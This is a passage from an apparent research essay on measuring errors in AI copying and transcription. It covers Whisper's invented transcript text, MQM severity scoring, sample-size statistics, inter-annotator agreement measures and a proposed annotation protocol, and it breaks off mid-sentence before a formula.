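In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 52% of the 141 who currently used these systems considered the errors insignificant or minor. However, respondents were giving an overall impression and could judge only the errors they had noticed.

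### Inventions in speech transcripts

Transcription is much like copying, because a transcript should contain exactly the words someone spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's transcription system Whisper on 13,140 short recordings. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury.

The researchers used Whisper to transcribe every recording twice in the spring of 2023. They looked for cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the person said, then checked these by hand. They found invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rate per transcript was slightly lower, at 312 out of 26,280, or 1.2%, because for some recordings only one of the two transcripts contained invented text. The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any invention that was identical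 both times.

Koenecke and colleagues classified the inventions by type of harm rather than severity. Of the 312 transcripts, 19% contained violent, sexual or stereotyping content, 13% contained false associations such as made-up names or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority such as a video presenter. In all, 38% had at least one of these harms. A court or a hospital can use these categories to see what might go wrong, but they cannot replace a severity scale, because the 38% figure counts an invented illness and "Thank you for watching!" equally.

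Word error rate doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. When one speaker described a family waving from a truck, Whisper added, "That was pretty, extremely barbaric." These five words make the speaker sound cruel. In other transcripts, Whisper got stuck repeating a phrase. Such repetition can add far more words and so give a worse word error rate, even though it has little effect on the meaning.

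Koenecke and colleagues also point out that readers can recover from some errors. Anyone who reads "orchestra violence" will guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but a fluent invented sentence gives them no sign that it is false. The same applies to copying. A nurse who sees "5x mg" will check the dose, while "50 mg" looks like an ordinary prescription. Evaluators should therefore consider how easily a reader would notice an error when they rate its severity.

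When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. Some of the improvement could have been luck, because Whisper's output varies from run to run. But 125 of the recordings had resulted in invented text in both spring tests, so most of the improvement must be real. Koenecke and colleagues think a November update to Whisper was responsible.

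The researchers found no comparable inventions when they gave the same 187 recordings to systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies. This comparison was unfair to Whisper because they had selected the recordings on which it failed. The other systems might have failed on different ones.

### Small and large samples

Even with good severity levels, a score can be unreliable if the sample is too small. Lommel and colleagues argue that small, medium and large samples need different mathematics. The ordinary formula suits only medium samples, of 500 to 5,000 words, and works best near the length for which a project set its pass mark.

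Long samples are difficult to score because people's tolerance for errors doesn't grow in proportion to length. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that one major mistranslation was enough to fail a one-page sample. The ordinary formula would then allow about seven times as many errors in a seven-page sample, but the buyer wanted to fail it at three or four. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which readers who have already seen some errors become more alert to the next.

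They therefore asked quality specialists how many errors they would accept at several text lengths, and fitted a logarithmic curve to the answers. On this curve, the number of acceptable errors rises more and more slowly as the text gets longer. This reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it, because the number never stops rising, so a long enough document can still pass with a wrong dose.

For samples under about 250 words, a single error can decide the result, and evaluators often disagree about single errors. Lommel and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a stable score requires more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. Even that sample may be too small, because the statistics assume that errors are independent and evenly spread through the text, and the researchers acknowledge that neither assumption is true.

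In verbatim tasks, a program can check whole documents, so the remaining uncertainty is about how the model will do on the next one. Copying errors cluster because a model can lose its place, so ten thousand words from one document reveal much less about a model than the same number from a hundred documents.

Freitag and colleagues found a similar effect in translation. With a budget of 900 segment ratings, they ranked systems more accurately by rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than by rating longer stretches of fewer documents. Copying benchmarks should likewise use many documents, with the document as the unit for calculating uncertainty.

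For very small samples, Lommel and colleagues recommend statistical quality control, which factories use to judge large batches of goods from a few items. It gives the probability that a good or bad batch will pass a given test, rather than a quality score. It also suits critical errors, which may be too rare to appear in a benchmark.

Suppose a model copies 300 documents without a critical error. If its true rate of documents with such errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

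(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A model that makes no critical errors in 300 documents could still have a critical error rate as high as about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of documents, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 documents without an error. If the model makes one critical error in 300 documents, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

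A strict test can also reject good models. If a hospital accepts only models with no critical errors in 300 documents, a model with a true critical error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% still has a 26% chance of failing. The hospital might accept this to protect patients, but a single critical error is weak evidence for ranking one model below another.

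Asgari and colleagues refined a prompt and reduced major omissions from 61 to zero across 25 notes. By the same calculation, up to 11% of notes could still contain one, at 95% confidence. The rate on new consultations could be higher still, because the researchers refined the prompt on the same transcripts they used to test it. The calculation assumes that the test documents are a random sample of the model's future work, so 300 perfect copies of short emails would provide little evidence that the model copies contracts accurately.

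## Agreement between annotators

An error score depends partly on who marked the errors. If two evaluators independently mark the same text very differently, a score based on either person's marks is a poor measure of the text. Researchers therefore measure inter-annotator agreement. In translation, agreement is low even among professionals, but some of the reasons don't apply to copied text.

### Four things to agree on

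Annotators can disagree about whether an error exists, where it is, what type it is and how severe it is. For example, output B in the warfarin example drops the "not" from "do not exceed". One annotator might highlight "not" in the source and call it a critical omission, while another highlights "do exceed" in the output and calls it a major mistranslation. Both noticed the same problem, but a program that compares the highlighted characters will find no overlap and may count two errors, each found by only one annotator.

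Disagreements about an error's severity change an MQM score directly, while disagreements about its type usually affect only the separate counts of additions and omissions. Disagreements about the exact boundaries of a span affect neither. Many studies combine several kinds of disagreement into a single agreement figure, so a low figure may not show what the annotators disagreed about.

### Correcting for chance

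Suppose two annotators check 100 segments of copied text. Both flag the same 2 segments as containing an error, each flags 3 more that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 92. They agree on 94 segments, but because each flags only 5, they would agree on most segments even if they picked those 5 at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

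κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In the example, the probability that both people flag a segment by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the probability that neither does is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only 0.37.

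The table compares this result with two other cases.

| Case | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare errors | 2 | 6 | 92 | 94% | 0.37 |
| Rare errors, one more in common | 3 | 4 | 93 | 96% | 0.58 |
| Common errors | 47 | 6 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 |

The same raw agreement can give a kappa of 0.88 when errors are common and 0.37 when they are rare. Kappa is also unstable when errors are rare, and can rise from 0.37 to 0.58 if the annotators flag one more segment in common. Good models make few copying errors, so a study of agreement on their output needs either a very large sample or one that deliberately includes many flawed copies.

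Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped some items. It compares the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For the first case in the table, alpha is also 0.37. Alpha can weight disagreements by size, which is useful for severity and scores. The version for numerical scores squares the differences, so scores of 0 and 5 for the same segment count as 25 times as large a disagreement as scores of 0 and 1.

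Researchers often treat 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, published by researchers at Apple in October 2026, uses this threshold but suggests it may be unrealistic for a task as subjective as MQM.

### Comparing error spans

Kappa requires a fixed list of items, such as segments or words. Annotators decide for themselves where an error span begins and ends, so researchers often measure agreement on spans with F1:

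F1 = 2 × characters both people marked / (characters A marked + characters B marked)

One machine translation into Spanish had "había sido" ("had been") where it needed "había ido" ("had gone"). One annotator marked "sido", which has 4 characters, and another marked "había sido", which has 10 with the space. Their character-level F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 10), or 0.57, although they probably had the same error in mind. A looser version of F1 counts two spans as a match if they share at least one character, which would give these annotators a perfect score.

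F1 excludes text that neither person marked, so a large amount of clean text can't inflate it. For whole segments in the example with rare errors, F1 is 2 × 2 / (5 + 5), or 0.40. But F1 doesn't correct for chance, so we can't compare it directly with kappa or alpha.

### What professional translators disagreed about

The Spanish example comes from *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* (Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, 2014). Professional translators applied MQM to 150 sentences in each of four language pairs (English to and from Spanish and German), with three to five people annotating each set. The study mostly used machine translations that needed only one to three corrections, so that overlapping errors would not confuse the results.

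The annotators differed greatly in how many errors they found. In the same 150 Spanish–English sentences, one person marked 98 errors and another marked 255. Kappa, calculated word by word, ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 for individual pairs of annotators and averaged 0.30. Earlier tests in which people only ranked translations had somewhat higher average kappas, from 0.32 to 0.40. Lommel and colleagues point out that annotators don't guess at random when they are unsure, so kappa may understate their agreement.

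Word-by-word kappa can obscure whether annotators disagree about which errors are present or which words to mark. Three people annotated the sentence with "había sido". Annotators 2 and 3 found the same two errors but marked different spans, and their kappa was 0.53. Annotator 1 found an error that annotator 3 missed, but their spans were otherwise similar and their kappa was 0.89. If we compare only the types of error each person found, the order reverses. Agreement is then perfect between annotators 2 and 3 and 0.67 between annotators 1 and 3.

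The error that two of the three missed shows why it is hard to agree on error types. The translation had "Es" ("is") for "You're". An annotator could call this a mistranslation because the verb has the wrong meaning, an omission because the formal pronoun "usted" is missing, or an agreement error because the verb doesn't match an unstated "tú". The choice depends on which correct Spanish sentence the annotator has in mind. In a copying task, the only correct sentence is the source, so this ambiguity should be much less common.

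Across the four language pairs, Lommel and colleagues also compared the annotators two at a time and calculated how often one marked a type of error in a sentence and the other did not.

| Error type | Only one of two annotators marked it |
|---|---|
| Addition | 2.1–4.8% of comparisons |
| Omission | 5.2–7.6% |
| Mistranslation | 22.8–27.1% |

These figures don't show that annotators were better at agreeing on additions and omissions. Few sentences contain an addition, so two people will usually agree that a sentence has none, as they did for the 92 clean segments in the worked example. To judge agreement on additions, we would also need to know how often both people marked one.

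The researchers responded by simplifying the list of error types. As Lommel and colleagues explain in *Using a New Analytic Measure*, annotators seemed to choose between "terminology" and "mistranslation" mostly by the length of the error, so the researchers merged the two. They also wrote a decision tree to help annotators choose a type. Such changes can make labels more consistent, but they do little to help an annotator who didn't notice the error.

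### Errors that annotators miss

Later studies suggest that overlooked errors are a major cause of low agreement. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators review existing error marks and delete, change or add to them. The texts were Chinese–English and English–German news translations from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Some reviewers saw their own earlier marks, and others saw marks by another person or an automatic system. Nobody told them where the marks came from.

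| Earlier marks by | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks, as a share of earlier marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another person | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

Annotators who reviewed their own work kept most of their marks, but they also found many errors they had missed. Much of the disagreement in an ordinary MQM study may therefore come from two people overlooking different errors. Missed errors don't explain all of the disagreement, because reviewers also deleted more than a fifth of other people's marks.

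Review improved agreement modestly. Character F1 between two people was 0.31 to 0.35 after one round, and 0.36 to 0.39 after different people had reviewed the two sets of marks.

The review also carried a risk, because some reviewers evidently trusted marks that were already on the page. Riley and colleagues added false major-error marks to one document for each language pair, on words that no annotator had marked. Reviewers left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in the Chinese–English document and 24.8% in the English–German one. One reviewer accepted 78.8%.

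How thoroughly people search also depends on the procedure. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares error marks made using a method called RATE with the official marks from WMT. RATE annotators found 90% of the errors that the WMT annotators had marked, but the WMT annotators had found only 21% of the errors marked with RATE. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from errors that only RATE annotators marked, which is consistent with the WMT annotators having missed errors. However, some of the extra marks may be trivial, because RATE has a severity level for negligible or arguable errors.

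In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), annotators applied MQM either to one translation at a time or to two translations of the same text side by side. Three professional translators judged each text in both ways. The researchers first checked whether each annotator marked an error the same way when it appeared in two translations.

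| Language pair | Setting | Same span | Same span, type and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | One at a time | 26.8% | 24.3% |
| Chinese–English | Side by side | 67.5% | 66.9% |
| English–German | One at a time | 45.1% | 40.3% |
| English–German | Side by side | 78.7% | 77.7% |

Annotators who worked on one translation at a time marked the same span in both translations less than half the time. When they did, they also chose the same type and severity in about 90% of cases. They were inconsistent mostly in finding errors and choosing their boundaries, and much less in labeling them. These results only measure each annotator's consistency with themselves, and two annotators could each apply their own idea of "major" consistently and still disagree.

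Agreement between people improved much less. Song and colleagues used alpha to measure whether annotators' marks led to the same verdict on which of two translations was better. When annotators saw the translations side by side, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. The two kinds of annotation were done a year apart, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

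### Agreement on additions and omissions

The Apple study reports separate figures for additions and omissions. It compares three rounds of human MQM annotation from WMT 2023 and two rounds on translated web pages in 70 language pairs. Four language models also annotated the texts, with instructions similar to the human annotators'. The table shows F1 for pairs of human rounds and for each model compared with the human rounds. Two annotations match if they share at least one character and, for additions and omissions, have the same error type.

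| Texts | Errors | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023 | All types | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| WMT 2023 | Omissions | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| WMT 2023 | Additions | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Web pages | All types | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Web pages | Omissions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
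| Web pages | Additions | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Human annotators agreed more on omissions than on additions in both sets of texts. Omissions were also more common, and agreement was generally higher for common types of error, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that omissions are easier to judge.

The low figures for both types combine several kinds of disagreement. If one annotator marks an omission and the other doesn't, the second may have missed it, marked a different place or labeled it a mistranslation. An F1 of 0.36 therefore doesn't show how often annotators who noticed the same missing words disagreed about whether leaving them out was an error.

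In the WMT texts, annotators agreed more on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33), but on the web pages they agreed more on minor errors (0.27) than on major ones (0.20). Two annotators counted as agreeing only if they had found the same error, so these figures don't measure agreement on severity alone.

Annotators rarely agreed on which segments had no errors, with an F1 of 0.10 for the WMT texts and 0.18 for the web pages. The segments were often several paragraphs long, and someone can nearly always find a small imperfection in a passage of that length. Verbatim tasks avoid this problem when the output is identical to the source, because a program can confirm the match.

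The studies by Riley, Song and the Apple researchers all use WMT 2023 translations in the same two language pairs, so they are not fully independent. This makes the web pages a useful addition. Agreement on them was lower still, with alpha for MQM scores below 0.667 in nearly all of the 70 language pairs.

### Language models as error annotators

In the WMT texts, all four models came close to human agreement on mistranslations, the most common type of error, scoring 0.32 to 0.37 compared with 0.37 between humans. Most of them did much worse on omissions. GPT-OSS-120B equaled the human figure for mistranslations but scored only 0.14 for omissions, compared with 0.36 between humans. Gemini's gap was smaller. The difficulty with omissions fits the results of AbsenceBench, where models had trouble noticing deleted lines. The Apple researchers ran the models in April and May 2026, mostly with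 little or no extended reasoning, and stronger models are now available.

On overall MQM scores for the web pages, Gemini agreed with human annotators significantly better than the annotators agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs. This is weaker evidence of Gemini's skill than it seems, because 20 of the 25 were among the 32 pairs without English, where human agreement was especially low. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, human agreement was near zero or negative, and Gemini agreed much better with one human round than with the other. The researchers suggest that one of the rounds had problems and models could help identify such rounds.

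Some of the models' low agreement comes from difficulty in reporting where errors are. When the models gave character positions, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words the models marked as wrong. The researchers therefore searched for those words and used their first occurrence, which can be the wrong one if a phrase appears more than once. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), which describes Google's entries in a WMT competition, 21% of the error spans in the 2024 English–German data were not unique.

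WMT runs an annual competition for programs that detect translation errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports that the best programs in 2025 reached a character F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. The competition didn't account for error types or omissions, so these results don't show how well the programs found additions or omissions.

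Automatic systems both miss errors and mark correct text. *In the Blind* (2026) compares human marks with those of xCOMET, a metric trained on human judgments of translations, on 542 documents from WMT 2025 that contained at least one human mark. xCOMET found 45.8% of the human error spans, but only 19.8% of its marks overlapped with one. Some of the others may be real errors, since human annotators miss many. Measured agreement also depends heavily on which human annotations are used. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (RATE), two automatic systems found 81% to 85% of the errors marked by WMT's annotators but only 33% to 44% of those marked with RATE.

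Averaging scores across segments can also make a weak system look accurate. Suppose nine segments have no errors and a tenth has ten. A program that never marks anything is right about nine of the segments, so if each segment counts equally, it may score 90% without finding any errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) therefore pools the errors from all segments before calculating precision and recall. Pooling is even more important for copying tasks, where most segments may have no errors.

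The 2026 competition also pools errors, weighting major errors four times as heavily as minor ones. According to WMT (2026), participants report omissions in a separate field, as none, minor or major. This is better than ignoring omissions, but the field can record only one per segment. The organizers presented their findings in October 2026 under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators" (program on *WMT26*). Judging by the subtitle, small models with public weights seem to have kept up with larger ones, but we can't tell from it how close any model came to human agreement.

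A model's error marks depend on its instructions. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted GPT-4.1 mini separately for errors of accuracy, fluency and consistency. In early tests on speech transcripts, the model marked fillers such as "um" as errors, so they added a rule to ignore fillers. In a verbatim task, the right rule would depend on the specification, since a court transcript might have to keep every "um" while a published interview could leave them out.

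Missed errors are a bigger problem than wrong labels for automatic systems too. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting errors in translations involving Arabic dialects. The system missed spans, or marked spans that matched no human mark, much more often than it gave a matched span the wrong type. Combining the marks of several systems didn't solve this, because agreement among systems can't reveal an error that none of them marked.

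### What carries over to verbatim tasks

In a verbatim task, the source and the copy are in the same language, so a program can match their words and find every difference, with the same result every time. In translation, even deciding which words correspond requires judgment. Carl and Toledo Báez, in *Machine translation errors and the translation process*, had translators divide each source and its translation into matching groups of words before labeling the errors, and studied agreement on both steps.

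The resulting alignment also gives the place and type of each difference, which leaves people with three judgments to make:

- **Authorization:** does the specification allow the difference?
- **Grouping:** which differences belong to the same error?
- **Severity:** how much does the error matter?

These studies all measured agreement on translations. None measured agreement on authorization, grouping or severity in a verbatim task, so the hypothesis that agreement would be higher there is untested.

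The hypothesis is plausible because software would remove what seems to be the largest source of disagreement, which is that one person notices an error and another misses it. Annotators would also no longer have to imagine a correct translation before choosing an error type. Song and colleagues found that when annotators marked the same span again, they usually gave it the same label. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that different people would choose the same labels.

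The Apple study suggests that an explicit rule about an easily recognized fault can also help human annotators agree. In the WMT 2025 data, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators had instructions to give any translation in the wrong variety a score of zero, and alpha between them exceeded 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, and their agreement with people was worse than chance. But the rule applied to whole texts and divided them into zeros and much higher scores, which makes a high alpha easier to reach, and judging whether one changed word matters is a subtler task.

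Agreement could still be low if the specification is vague. In the test with parent-teacher interviews, for example, two annotators could see the same reworded quote and disagree about whether the instruction allowed it. Highlighting the difference wouldn't resolve that disagreement or show them how many errors to count. Written rules could settle many of these cases, but the severity of a change such as output A's extra advice would often remain a matter of opinion.

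To test whether missed errors cause most of the disagreement, researchers could give two groups of annotators the same flawed copies and the same specification. One group would see every difference highlighted, and the other would find the errors unaided. If missed errors are the main cause, the first group should agree much more about which copies contain errors. The researchers could then measure how well that group agrees on whether each difference was authorized, whether each pair of neighboring or repeated differences counts as one error, and how severe each error is, using only the errors that everyone marked for the severity comparison.

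Asking about individual differences would also reduce the problem with rare errors, because the calculation would exclude identical text. Kappa could still be misleading if nearly every difference were unauthorized, since annotators would then agree by chance most of the time. The test should therefore include many authorized differences, such as line breaks that the specification allows. These would also show whether annotators were accepting everything the software highlighted, as some of Riley and colleagues' reviewers did with the planted errors.

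## Adapting a translation framework to verbatim tasks

No published work seems to apply MQM to copying or extraction. But researchers have applied similar error schemes to summaries, simplified text and live captions, where the source and output are in the same language.

### An MQM scheme for summaries

*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) adapts MQM into a scheme called PolyTope and uses it to compare ten summarizing programs on 150 news articles. For each error, an annotator highlights the words, then chooses one of eight error types and one of eight labels for the affected part of the sentence, such as subject, number or function word. A fixed table then gives the severity. For example, an omitted number is critical, an added number is major, and any error in a function word is minor. The penalties for minor, major and critical errors are in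 the ratio 1:5:10.

Five of the types concern accuracy: addition, omission, two kinds of inaccuracy, and a reversal of positive and negative, such as a dropped "not". The other three are duplication, word form and word order. Huang and colleagues had to redefine addition as irrelevant text taken from the source, because a summary should contain only what matters. PolyTope counts invented text as an inaccuracy if it is false. Output A's "Consult your doctor." doesn't clearly fit any of these types, since it is neither from the source nor false.

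Annotators' scores on 20 documents correlated at 0.86. This is high, but two annotators can give a summary the same score after marking different errors.

The programs that copied whole sentences never misrepresented the source. Nearly all their errors were additions and omissions, and the rest were duplications. BART, which writes its own sentences, still scored best. An older model misrepresented the source 304 times, compared with 14 times for a version of it that could copy words directly. Huang and colleagues write that this copying mechanism also caused additions, because the model tended to copy for too long. But they counted slightly fewer additions with the mechanism (117) than without it (125).

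PolyTope's scores can also look too generous. One 60-word summary with two critical errors and two major ones scored 75 out of 100, although PolyTope defines a critical error as one that makes the text unfit for use.

### Insertions, deletions and substitutions in simplified text

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, studied sentences that people or models had rewritten in simpler English. Annotators compared each sentence with the original and separately graded the information inserted, deleted and substituted. A grade of 0 meant no change or a trivial one, 1 meant a larger change that kept the main idea, and 2 meant a change that lost the main idea. Annotators gave gibberish its own label.

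Three crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test graded each pair of sentences. The table shows how often at least two of the three chose the same grade, first for all pairs and then for pairs in which most graders saw a change.

| Change | Majority grade, all pairs | Majority grade, changed pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 96% | 77% | 0.425 |
| Deletion | 96% | 92% | 0.639 |
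| Substitution | 95% | 74% | 0.200 |

Deletions were the most common change. In Newsela, a collection of news stories simplified by professionals, 83.7% of the sentences had a deletion graded 1 or 2, compared with 31.3% for insertions and 4.6% for substitutions. Many of these deletions were probably deliberate, since simplifying a text involves leaving things out. The annotators graded how much each change mattered without deciding whether the task allowed it.

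A short deletion could still receive the worst grade. One source sentence let readers add cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence dropped those four words, so it seemed to give the same permission for the original version.

Automatic similarity measures detected deletions much better than the other changes. BERTScore's correlation with severity was −0.75 for deletions, −0.40 for insertions and −0.13 for substitutions.

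### Live captions

The closest precedent is the NER model, a standard method for evaluating live television captions in the language of the broadcast. It developed from word error rate, not from MQM. Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality*, describe how an evaluator compares the captions with a transcript and classifies every difference. Some differences are "correct editions", such as leaving out "you know", and have no penalty. The others have one of three severity levels:

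- **Minor (0.25 points):** viewers can still understand the caption.
- **Standard (0.5 points):** the caption confuses viewers and loses information.
- **Serious (1 point):** the caption gives false information that viewers could believe.

If N is the number of words in the captions, E the penalty for editing errors and R the penalty for speech recognition errors, then:

accuracy = 100 × (N − E − R) / N

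This scheme already separates allowed differences from errors and treats a believable falsehood as worse than obvious nonsense, both of which verbatim tasks need. Its pass mark of 98, which came from tests with viewers, is far too lenient for copying a contract because it would allow 20 serious errors in 1,000 words.

### Six premises

The case for adapting MQM to verbatim tasks has six premises:

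1. The specification settles which differences are allowed.
2. A program can find every difference.
3. Evaluators can group differences into errors consistently.
4. Severity levels track the consequences of errors.
5. Annotators agree well enough.
6. The total score ranks systems as users would.

A benchmark that doesn't publish a total score can do without the sixth.

### What a specification can settle

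People can share a set of rules and still disagree about what a text is for, as Romero-Fresco and colleagues found among caption evaluators. Some regarded live captions as transcribed speech and accepted "However he decided to go" without a comma. Others regarded them as written text, which some deaf viewers read as a second or third language, and marked the missing comma as a minor error. Clearer definitions of the severity levels would not have resolved this disagreement.

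But evaluators need to settle each such question only once. AI-Media, a captioning company, asked the researchers to help write common criteria, and they found a compromise between the two views. The designers of a copying benchmark could likewise add a ruling to the specification whenever a new question arises, then rescore earlier outputs. This is harder with records of real chats, because evaluators have to guess what each user wanted.

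### Finding and grouping the differences

A program that checks for additions and omissions needs a correct text to compare the output with. For an exact copy, this is the source, though someone has to transcribe it first if it is a scanned page. An open-ended edit has many acceptable results, so evaluators can compare only the parts of the document that had to stay the same. This comparison measures damage to those parts, and evaluators need another method to check the edit itself.

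A different objection to grouping is that errors have no natural boundaries. Devaraj and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each sentence one grade for each type of change, but that method counts a sentence with three wrong numbers the same as a sentence with one. A written rule would make the counts consistent. For example, evaluators could count changes in the same sentence as one error if fewer than three unchanged words separate them.

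Even when applied consistently, this rule can be unfair because it counts a completely rewritten sentence as one error but five scattered slips as five. The number of affected words therefore still matters.

### Severity and consequences

The main objection to severity levels is that a general scale can misjudge a particular kind of text, and PolyTope's table is an example. In the table, every error in a function word is minor, and function words include auxiliary verbs. If a model changes "the Buyer shall pay" to "the Buyer may pay", it turns a duty into a choice. An annotator who labels "shall" a function word will still record a minor error, while one who labels the phrase a predicate will record a critical error.

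A specification can avoid this by listing "shall" and "may" as critical content for contracts. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach for historical archives, in which people would mark names, dates and identifiers in advance so that evaluators could check them separately.

This makes the premise plausible, but it needs testing for each use. The viewer tests behind the NER model show how to do this. There seem to be no equivalent tests of whether lawyers or pharmacists would grade copying errors the way annotators do.

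### Agreement and rankings

The study of simplified text is evidence that the low agreement among translation annotators does not come from the difficulty of comparing two languages. Its annotators worked in one language with only three types of change, and alpha was still just 0.200 for substitutions.

However, those annotators had to find the changes themselves, and substitutions were rare, which tends to lower alpha. Their agreement on grades was better, at 74% to 92% for changed pairs. But these percentages overstate the agreement, because three people choosing mostly between two grades will often produce a majority by chance.

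The evidence from caption evaluators is more encouraging. In the largest NER evaluation, their accuracy scores differed by about 0.1 percentage points, which is a twentieth of the 2-point penalty for captions that score 98. But evaluators can give similar scores without marking the same errors, so the premise remains unproven for individual judgments.

Captions also show a problem with total scores. Romero-Fresco and Fresno, in *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, compared captions that Google and Microsoft systems produced in 2018. Microsoft's captions had about 21 errors per minute and Google's had 28, and Microsoft scored slightly higher, at 96% compared with 95.5%. But 35% of Microsoft's errors were standard or serious, compared with 20% of Google's, so Microsoft made about 7.4 such errors per minute and Google about 5.6.

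The ranking therefore depends on the penalty for minor errors. By these rounded figures, Google would have scored higher if that penalty had been less than about 0.11 points instead of 0.25. Viewers might not have preferred Google's captions, though, because many of its minor errors were missing punctuation, which made some passages hard to follow. Reporting each severity level separately avoids this dependence on the penalty.

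### Is a comparison program enough?

Human annotation is unnecessary for some content, such as API keys, because a program can find every difference and check it against a list of critical content.

Prose is harder because a low overall error rate can hide serious errors. Gardella and colleagues tested text recognition on 175 documents from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Their prompt told models to keep the original spelling and not to invent missing text. The best model had a median character error rate of 1.72%. Yet models corrected some spelling mistakes, added names to lists, and replaced people and countries with different ones, often where the page was perfectly legible. The researchers chose these examples by hand and didn't count how often such errors occurred.

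A program could find all of these changes by comparing the output with a correct transcript, and a list of names would help it recognize the worst ones. But the list would not cover every harmful change. Programs can also be too strict. Captions of a sports match left out 87 words of commentary describing the play. Human evaluators accepted the omission because viewers could see the action, but an AI tool built by Romero-Fresco and colleagues counted several errors.

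That tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a current model would probably do better if the specification explained the exception. Models may therefore take over many of the remaining judgments. *DOCR-Inspector* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to recognize 28 types of error in text extracted from document images. On passages of text, the model's F1 score for identifying error types was 80.2, compared with 32.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the first stage of training, it often reported errors in correct text, so a second stage penalized false alarms. People would still need to check a sample of any model's judgments.

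### A protocol

The following protocol gives the comparison to a program and leaves the doubtful cases to people:

1. **Write the specification.** State where the passage begins and ends, how strict the comparison is, which changes are allowed and which content is critical. Include rules for grouping errors and breaking ties between alignments.
2. **Plant test changes.** Insert known errors and known permitted changes into copies of some outputs. Doing this before normalization also tests whether the program hides any errors.
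3. **Normalize both texts.** Remove only the differences that the specification allows everywhere.
4. **Align the texts.** A program labels each difference as an addition, an omission or a substitution, searches for moved passages, and marks changes to critical content.
5. **Judge the remaining differences.** Two annotators independently decide whether each highlighted difference is authorized, unauthorized or unclear, and grade the unauthorized ones. A third person settles disagreements.
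6. **Report each type separately.** Remove the planted changes first. Then publish the number of additions, omissions and substitutions, their severity, the amount of text affected and any unclear cases.

Highlighting helps annotators notice a difference, but they may still accept a harmful one. Planted errors measure how often this happens. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), every 100 translated segments included 12 checks with one planted error each, and annotators passed roughly two-thirds of the checks. Someone also has to confirm that each planted change is an error. *XQ-MEval* (2026) used AI to insert errors into perfect translations, then had native speakers verify the errors.

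The framework needs to specify permitted changes because annotators can also mark passages that contain no error. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of annotators passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly over half.

Some planted errors, such as a moved clause, should affect more than one sentence. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that annotators marked an average of 2.31 errors in ordinary documents and 2.37 in deliberately incoherent ones, so they barely responded to problems between segments.

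The results can also correct the final count. Suppose annotators reject a share h of the planted errors and a share f of the permitted changes. If they reject r of n real differences, the estimated number of unauthorized changes is:

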